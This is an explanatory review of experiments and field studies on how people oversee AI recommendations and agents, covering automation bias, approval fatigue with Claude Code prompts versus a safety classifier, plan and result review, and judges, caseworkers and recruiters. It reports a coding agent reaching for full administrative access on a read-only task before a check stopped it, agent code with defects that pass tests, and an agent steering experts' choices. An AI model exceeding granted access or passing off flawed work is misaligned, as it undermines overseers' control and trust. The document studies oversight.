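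People shown a recommendation required less evidence before reporting a theme than people working alone. Their criterion was lower by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 when an explanation was added. With the hypothesis-driven design it was lower by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy and the ability to detect a theme did not differ significantly between the groups. Hypothesis-driven decisions took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for plain recommendations.

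Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a hidden bias, which in a criminal investigation could mean more false accusations. But people without AI were already very reluctant to report a theme (estimated criterion 1.16), so recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that does harm depends on how serious each kind of error is. The difference between the hypothesis-driven design and a plain recommendation was only 0.10, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.06, so it could be due to chance.

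The criterion in this experiment concerns themes in the words rather than whether to accept the AI's advice, so the results do not measure how often people followed wrong recommendations. The hypothesis-driven design eliminates overreliance in the strict sense because it gives no recommendation to accept, but people could still misread the evidence it selects.

### Making disagreement more work

Many systems let people accept an answer with one click but require them to type a replacement if they reject it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested this requirement in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. For each of ten tables, participants saw a figure attributed to an AI and marked it correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect.

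People who had to enter a value accepted more wrong figures, a result that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites as evidence of automation bias. They also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work of entering a value seems to have made people more willing to accept figures without making them worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones.

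This could still do serious harm if missing an error is worse than making an unnecessary correction. A company could avoid it by making accepting and correcting a recommendation take the same effort, or by letting reviewers flag an error for someone else to correct.

Sceptics of AI did better in this experiment, missing fewer errors although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues conclude that it matters who reviews an AI's work. However, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to reject figures.

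Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to later decisions. The result is evidence against the idea that correct early recommendations explain the heavy overreliance in experiments such as the mammogram study. It does not rule the idea out, because the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions at the start rather than three, and the participants shown wrong figures may not have noticed the errors.

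Participants would not have caught every error by trying harder. They caught 82% of figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, perhaps because people could not apply rules they did not understand, or because few expected to win it.

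People with no stake in a task may be especially sensitive to effort. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four studies all gave experts tasks that fitted their work. But the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were also doing familiar work, and wrong suggestions misled them badly.

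### Which designs improve discrimination

Some of these designs seem to improve discrimination, some mainly shift the criterion, and for others the published results leave the question open.

| Experiment and design | Change in behaviour | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, line through the largest mazes | Fewer wrong answers accepted, higher accuracy | Better discrimination |
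| Srinivasan and Thomason, explanations matched to trust | Wider gap between right and wrong answers accepted | Better discrimination, on evidence from small groups |
| Bo and colleagues, disclaimer on LSAT advice | Fewer wrong answers accepted, slightly more right ones | Possibly better discrimination |
| Bo and colleagues, highlighting or unstated answers on LSAT advice | Fewer wrong and right answers accepted | Mostly a criterion shift towards rejecting |
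| Bansal and colleagues, explanations on beer reviews and LSAT questions | More wrong and right answers accepted | Criterion shift towards accepting |
| Beck and colleagues, compulsory corrections | More wrong and right answers accepted | Criterion shift towards accepting |
| *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations | Fewer wrong answers accepted | Unclear |
| Lane and colleagues, narrative rationale | More deference to the AI | Unclear |
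| Benk and Miller, hypothesis-driven design | No recommendation to accept | Unclear |

The line through the maze and the counter-explanations gave people something specific to check in each case. The disclaimer was identical on right and wrong advice, so it could help people tell the two apart only by making them examine the advice more carefully. Bo and colleagues found that people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't, which is another reason to repeat the LSAT result before relying on it.

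## Experiments on approving and supervising AI agents

Most of the experiments so far gave people one recommendation at a time, and often a fifth or more of the recommendations were wrong. An AI agent, by contrast, may take hundreds of steps to finish a job and ask its user for approval before many of them, and nearly all of those requests are harmless. A user who stops watching returns to a long record of the agent's actions and a result that looks finished.

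Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mistake it made inside the company. The agent's task was to set up read-only access to billing data, but it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check stopped it. A developer who approves every action by hand might see dozens or hundreds of requests in a day, and would have had to notice that this one involved far more access than the task needed.

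Reading every request carefully is hard to justify when errors are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Peh and colleagues' formula for the best criterion implies that a user should lean towards approval unless allowing a dangerous command does about 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If blocking a safe command wastes a minute, the threshold is about 17 hours of lost work. Deleting a company's database could easily destroy more work than that, but few requests could do anything so serious.

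### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

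Anthropic compared the testers with Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a classifier (an automated check) reviews each action instead of the user. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, and the other cells of this table follow by subtraction:

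| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. If their failures had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, so they mostly noticed the same dangers as the classifier.

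Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, because people who have approved many harmless prompts may stop reading new ones. Growing trust could also produce it, since someone who has seen 50 safe commands has some reason to expect another. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start.

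The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance, but the experiment has limits. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans a week later. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

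Anthropic's post also doesn't give the share of safe commands that the testers blocked, so nobody can calculate their discrimination (d′). In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers rejected 3% of safe commands, their d′ was about 0.8 and their criterion about −1.5, which would mean they had some ability to recognise danger but leaned very strongly towards approval. If they rejected 14% of safe commands, they could not tell safe commands from dangerous ones. The post doesn't give this rate for the classifier in this experiment either, and a classifier that blocked many safe commands would be much less useful.

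The experiment tested only one way of involving a person, repeated requests for approval. It did not test showing people only the riskiest actions, explaining what a command would do, or requiring a reason for approval. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on). People who review a few such changes may check them more carefully than testers who have already clicked through 50 routine prompts, but the experiment provides no evidence either way.

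Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

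Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves people's own projects, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if the number of harmful actions was the same.

### Why users reject more plans than prompts

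Claude Code users approve 97% of individual prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users click by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. A careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

Users' settings are stronger evidence that they are tired of prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. Some 62% had either used a mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. An experiment that makes every tester answer every prompt therefore overstates how much human review happens in practice.

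When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single prompts. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but a higher rejection rate does not show that they catch more errors.

To compare reviewing plans with reviewing single commands, researchers would need to know which plans and commands were actually wrong, because rejection rates alone don't show how many errors users catch. Suppose half of all plans are flawed and users reject 39% of plans at random. They would accept 61% of the flawed ones. If 1% of commands are harmful and the 3% that users reject include all of them, reviewing single commands would catch every error, despite the much lower rejection rate.

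People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to errors. A user may reject a sound plan because reading it reminded them of a feature they forgot to mention. Rejecting a plan causes little disruption because the agent has not started work, but rejecting a command halfway through a task interrupts work the user wants finished.

In a study by He and colleagues, involving users in an agent's planning did not lead to appropriate trust, which gives some reason to doubt plan review. The study is cited in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026).

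### Questions that make people think about a plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether cognitive forcing improves how people review AI plans. They recruited 214 people online, who each reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers planted an error in three of the five plans: an incorrect step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. Each error carried over into the draft.

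Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were. They then went through one of four procedures:

- **Assumptions.** 45 people picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption the AI might have made in choosing it.
- **What if.** 50 people named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both.** 59 people answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
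- **No question.** 60 people clicked a button to proceed.

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. Ghosh and colleagues counted accepting a flawed plan or draft in the feedback as overreliance, and rejecting a sound one as underreliance.

Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question, and this difference was statistically significant. In the simple test, neither group differed significantly from the people who got no question. The paper concludes that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the comparison with no question is the one that matters to a company deciding whether to add it.

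The test may also make the difference between the two questions look more certain than it is. The published effect size is consistent with treating each person's answers on the three flawed plans as independent, but someone who misses one error is probably more likely to miss another.

A second analysis, using a model that accounted for repeated answers and differences between tasks, seems to contradict the first. In the simple averages, people who got the assumptions question gave the most accurate feedback, followed by those with both questions, no question and the what-if question. The model reverses this order. Its estimated odds of accurate feedback were about 55% lower with the assumptions question than with no question. Flawed plans were also harder to judge than sound ones in the averages, but easier in the model.

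One possible explanation is that the model predicts inaccurate feedback and the paper labels the result as accurate. If so, the assumptions question did help, by a fair amount. The published text does not settle this, so the question's effect remains unclear.

The groups did not differ significantly in underreliance, so there is no sign that the assumptions question just made people more suspicious. Overall mental workload did not differ significantly either. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful, although it was associated with the highest overreliance. The study by Ghosh and colleagues is thus another case in which people's opinions of a design are a poor guide to how well it works.

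### Checking an agent's work afterwards

Many people would rather leave an agent running and check the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this kind of review, each with 12 participants. They used Magentic-UI, an experimental web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research. The agent shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots, and it asks for approval before an irreversible step.

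In the first study, employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. In one, they had to calculate how much a family with two small children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. For six participants, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of them noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

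Other errors were visible in the browser but not in the agent's record of its work. One participant who ordered a pizza with two side dishes read in the record that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart held only two. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Participants also found the full record long and repetitive, so it did not help them much.

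The second study tested shorter records of finished tasks. Participants decided whether the agent's answer to a question was correct, or chose "insufficient information". Each record came with screenshots, and participants could still see the full log.

| Type of record | Right judgments when the answer was wrong | Right judgments when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
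| Written explanation with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the checklist on both correct and wrong answers, which suggests that it helped them tell the two apart rather than making them more suspicious. But each type of record came with its own three questions, so the checklist's questions may have been easier. The percentages are also very imprecise, because the study had 12 participants and two wrong answers per type of record.

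Participants who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked sensible, or that they would have done the task in a similar way. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price on one page, and a flowchart of the plan would not show that mistake. The checklist instead listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, along with choices the agent had made without asking, such as assuming that the family would bring no guests.

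For the final study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist, with clearer links to the agent's steps. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it. Their accuracy rose by an estimated 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than with the old interface.

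With only 12 people, the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Saving time is a benefit if accuracy stays the same, but the higher confidence is a risk because people who are sure of a wrong answer have little reason to check it again or ask a colleague.

### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can partly address this problem by running tests on an agent's code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined what happens when the tests pass but the code is wrong. Their 36 participants ranged from beginners to advanced Python programmers. Each used a coding agent on six short tasks, and the code had to pass a set of automatic checks before the participant could move on. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

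In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the checks. In one of these, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results, or 39%. They rarely failed through doing nothing, as this breakdown shows:

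| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked the code in some way beyond the required checks | 65 of 71 |
| Checked for a problem specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without a targeted test, bringing the total to 28. The most common reason for missing a defect was using checks that could not have revealed it. In 23 tasks, participants ran generic checks, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its own code. They could have exposed the missing refunds by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the total was zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

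Participants had little sense of when they had failed. In 34 of 43 tasks with an unfixed defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked better indicated whether they had fixed the defect, but mainly when comparing tasks done by the same person. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on average for the one they fixed.

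Participants took 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they noticed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time on repairs, so the difference does not show that slower review alone would catch more defects. Participants who noticed the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. A company that judged reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore mistake careful reading for inattention.

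Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern among 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the work into parts and examined what the agent had done, but they finished less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have delegated more and also made more mistakes.

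Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, more of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the evidence better, though they did not check more often. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because there was no comparison group without feedback. One participant also said the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions. Users of a real agent seldom get a list of the mistakes they missed.

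A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the defects varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for difficulty, but they treat it as suggestive.

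The programmers' 39% is well above the testers' 13.6%, but the two results come from very different tasks. The programmers had the requirements in writing and could test the code, and the agent made a mistake in four of the six tasks. The testers had to pick out one bad command from a stream of good ones. But the bad command was clearly dangerous, while the defects in the code were designed to be hard to see.

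### Agents that favour one reasonable option

An agent can also affect a result through choices that are not mistakes. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) questions the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves. The full paper, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, reports a trial with 50 analysts experienced in estimating the effects of programmes and policies.

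Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, evaluating an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether to expand the programme or end it. Along the way, they faced four decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs
- compare how farms changed over time (a method called difference-in-differences), or compare their levels with statistical adjustments
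- study all the cooperative's members, or only the farms enrolled in the programme
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each of these decisions and the final recommendation. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data unchanged, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

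Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Deference, the difference that the agent's preference made to how often analysts chose an option, was about 72 percentage points.

Many analysts probably had no opinion of their own before they saw the agent's. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. A first opinion thus gave limited protection, although these analysts stated their views by choice and were not required to write them down, as they would be in a judgment-first design.

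The agent's preference had a smaller and less certain effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option if the agent favoured it (p = 0.069). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 35 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or quite large.

The agent may have influenced the recommendation more through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's four randomly assigned analytical preferences, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. The preferences could matter this much if, for instance, the programme raised both yields and costs, because the choice of measure would then largely decide whether it looked worthwhile. An analyst who reviewed only the final recommendation, however carefully,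 would have missed that influence.

KIberblick reports that the researchers publicly registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration gives less protection against adjusting a plan to early results. Such adjustment could hardly account for a 72-point effect, but the late registration is another reason for caution about the borderline result on the recommendation.

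When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may still have been aware of its influence, since someone who accepts a good argument will naturally give it as their reason without saying where it came from. The trial cannot distinguish analysts whom the agent persuaded from those who just went along with it. Either way, a manager reading their explanations would not have learned how much the agent had shaped the work.

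Following the agent here was not overreliance in the strict sense, because both options were defensible. An analyst with no strong view loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. High deference on such questions also does not show that the analysts would have accepted a bad method, because the trial did not test whether they would object to a plainly wrong one.

Deference can still do harm when an organisation relies on the analyst for an independent judgment. The effect might be smaller with an ordinary agent, since this one was told to take a side and the analysts were new to farming data. But even when the researchers assigned the agent no preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. If two analysts used that agent and reached the same recommendation, their manager might take the second analysis as confirmation of the first, even though both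 rested on the agent's usual choices.

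## Field trials and records from working organisations

People in an experiment usually lose little by accepting a wrong recommendation, and they see more errors than most reviewers do at work. Field studies follow people doing their own jobs, where a mistake can put someone in jail or leave a child in danger. They may use the same system for years and go weeks without seeing it fail. They can also ask a colleague or look something up, which few experiments allow.

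Field studies usually lack a record of which AI recommendations were correct. A company's logs can show that users approve 97% of a coding agent's requests, but not how many of those requests were harmful. Researchers can seldom plant errors in real cases, so they cannot control how often the advice is wrong. Sometimes the decision itself makes it impossible to learn the right answer. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have come back for it.

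### A judge with and without a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The county ran a randomised trial for two and a half years, in which half of the eligible defendants had the assessment at their hearing (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

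Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found in preliminary data that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, then analysed 1,891 first arrests from a slightly updated version of the data. They knew what the tool recommended in every case, including those in which the judge did not see it:

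| Tool's recommendation | Judge set cash bail, recommendation hidden | Judge set cash bail, recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

Showing the judge the tool's recommendation raised agreement from 69.9% to 75.5%. Most of that agreement would have occurred anyway, so the second figure alone would overstate how often the judge deferred to the tool. This is a good reason to distrust approval rates taken from an organisation's records, which rarely include a group that worked without the AI.

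To judge whether decisions improved, the researchers counted a signature bond as right if the person then behaved well, and cash bail as right if the person would have misbehaved on a signature bond. Court records show what happened after each signature bond, but not what people given cash bail would have done on one, so nobody can count how many cash bail decisions were unnecessary.

Randomisation solves part of this problem. Chance decided which hearings included the assessment, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of those people received either a signature bond or unnecessary bail. If one group has more signature bonds that ended well, it must therefore have fewer unnecessary bail decisions, by the same amount:

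change in errors = change in signature bonds that ended badly − change in signature bonds that ended well

Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without the assessment, 600 signature bonds end well and 150 end badly. With it, 610 end well and 130 end badly. The judge has made 20 fewer risky releases and 10 fewer unnecessary bail decisions, so errors have fallen by 30, although the total is unknown.

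The method assumes that the assessment affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision, and that seeing it in one case does not influence the judge in the next. The second assumption is questionable, because a judge could learn from the tool and apply the lesson when its recommendation is hidden, which would make the measured effect too small.

In the trial, the assessment made no significant difference to the judge's errors, whether the researchers looked at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The results were similar when they separated cases by the tool's recommendation. The judge followed the tool slightly more often, but did not follow measurably more or fewer of its wrong recommendations. Researchers can't calculate an overreliance rate from the trial because nobody knows how many of the recommendations were wrong.

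Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. No group in the trial worked that way, so they calculated the highest and lowest error rates consistent with the outcomes they couldn't observe. These bounds were enough to show that the tool would have imposed unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge. Keeping the judge in charge was useful in this court, but showing the judge the recommendation achieved little.

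Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on AI in judicial decisions and concluded that AI aids have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Judges who went back to their old habits

A single average can miss how judges' behaviour changes after a court introduces a tool. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

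*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compared cases from just before and just after Travis County, Texas, introduced risk assessment overnight. Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months.

These judges did not simply defer to an algorithm, and they did not become more compliant with longer use. In the biography experiment by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, participants overrelied more as a long session went on. Judges have reasons to resist that online participants lack. They have years of experience and legal authority over the decision, and they may expect public criticism if someone they release commits a serious crime.

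Going back to old habits does not make judges better at finding a tool's errors, though. In Albright's study of Kentucky bail decisions, cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. That pattern gives little reason to think the judges were mainly correcting the tool's mistakes.

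### A fault in child-welfare scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied how staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handled wrong recommendations. The staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If the estimated risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the tool marked the call for "mandatory" investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

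The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores. The researchers recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores it did show, using records of 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

Workers took some notice of the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but among calls that met the tool's standard for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

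When the fault made a score too low, workers often acted as if they had seen the right one. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. They also seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigations into these underestimated calls led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of investigations into other calls with the same displayed scores.

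Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls shown as mandatory and 57% of those that the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels, but also about a third of all mandatory labels, so most of the overrides of wrong labels could reflect a general willingness to disagree. The nine-point gap corresponds to a discrimination (d′) of only about 0.2, though the true value is somewhat higher because the 66% includes the wrongly marked calls.

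The 57% is also a poor measure of the harm the fault did. Some of those calls would have led to an investigation without any score. "Wrong" means that the displayed score differed from the one the tool should have produced. A family with a correctly low score could still need help. The fault also did not affect families at random, because a false zero changes the score only if it replaces a value other than zero in the family's records.

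Workers may have avoided many errors without suspecting that the tool was wrong. They heard the call themselves and could look up the family's history in the original records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Skitka's flight simulator experiment showed that good information does not always prevent errors, but a hotline worker cannot do the job without at least considering the call.

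Workers may have mostly corrected low scores because failing to investigate could leave a child in danger, while an unnecessary visit usually seems less serious. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a Maryland study in which judges received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but often followed mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. In both places, people caught some kinds of error much better than others, and a single overreliance rate would hide that difference.

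### Recruiters with better and worse AI

When workplace records don't show which decisions were correct, researchers can hire professionals to do realistic work on cases with known answers. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters at their usual hourly rates, plus a bonus for accuracy, to assess 44 job applications each. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, and asked the recruiters to choose candidates on that ability alone.

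He randomly gave them no AI or one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and told them how accurate theirs was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, then assessed the other 32 without it. The figures below adjust for differences between recruiters and exclude 19 people who failed an attention check:

| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Seconds per application |
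|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Nearly 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters spent about 11 seconds less on each application with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI. Dell'Acqua interprets this as people "falling asleep at the wheel" when an AI is good. But recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the unusual result is the extra time recruiters spent with the 75% AI. His other measure of effort, how often recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, did not differ significantly.

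His mathematical model explains why better AI could reduce effort. Examining an application properly takes effort, C, and a recruiter does so only if the AI's signal leaves the chance of a good candidate between C and 1 − C. A more accurate AI pushes more candidates outside that range, so the recruiter examines fewer. Because proper examination always gives the right answer in the model, a moderately better AI can make the final decisions worse.

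The evidence for that last step is weak. Recruiters made slightly fewer correct decisions with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.52). A ten-point score that combined the decision with the recruiter's confidence showed a clearer difference, of borderline significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He also points out that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI (one had performed "very well" in the past and the other just "well", for example), so the wording might have influenced them more than the stated accuracy.

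Collins also objects to the title's metaphor, because the recruiters intervened too often. Those using the AI that was 85% accurate were right 74% of the time, so they would have done better by following it every time.

People can both over-rely and under-rely on the same AI. The averages in the table imply that recruiters accepted about 48% of the 85%-accurate AI's wrong recommendations and rejected about 22% of its right ones. They also imply that recruiters accepted only about 5% of the 75%-accurate AI's wrong recommendations, which is hard to believe of people who misjudged 28% of applications on their own. The direction of this difference fits Dell'Acqua's argument that people checked the weaker AI more carefully, but its size needs confirmation. The experiment used paid professional recruiters, but they worked for only about an hour and met errors often, so it didn't test long use or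 rare failures.

### Bankers, loan officers and customers

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. They used old loans, so they knew which borrowers had defaulted. Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing an AI's risk rating, and recommended whether to invest. Two of each banker's recommendations were chosen at random, and the banker earned €10 for each correct one.

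The bankers moved towards the AI after seeing its ratings, but their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. On average, they were three percentage points less accurate than the AI, but the difference was not significant. Since there were only two options, each disagreement either corrected an error or introduced one. In every 100 recommendations, the bankers must therefore have corrected about 13 or 14 of the AI's errors and replaced about 16 or 17 of its right answers with wrong ones.

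Yang and colleagues then gave customers visiting the bank's branches money to invest and advice on ten of these loans. Some received the AI's own recommendations, and others received recommendations from a banker working with the AI. Customers followed the recommendations from the banker and AI more closely, particularly for riskier loans. They followed them about as closely when the researchers described them as a banker's advice without mentioning the AI. A follow-up online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement increased customers' emotional trust, with no sign that they expected better advice.

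Seven of the ten recommendations were right with or without the banker, so having a human in the loop made customers trust the advice more without making it more accurate. Customers earned more as a result because most of the advice was good. With a worse AI, the same trust could lead them to accept more bad advice, so an organisation that advertises human review should check that the review catches errors.

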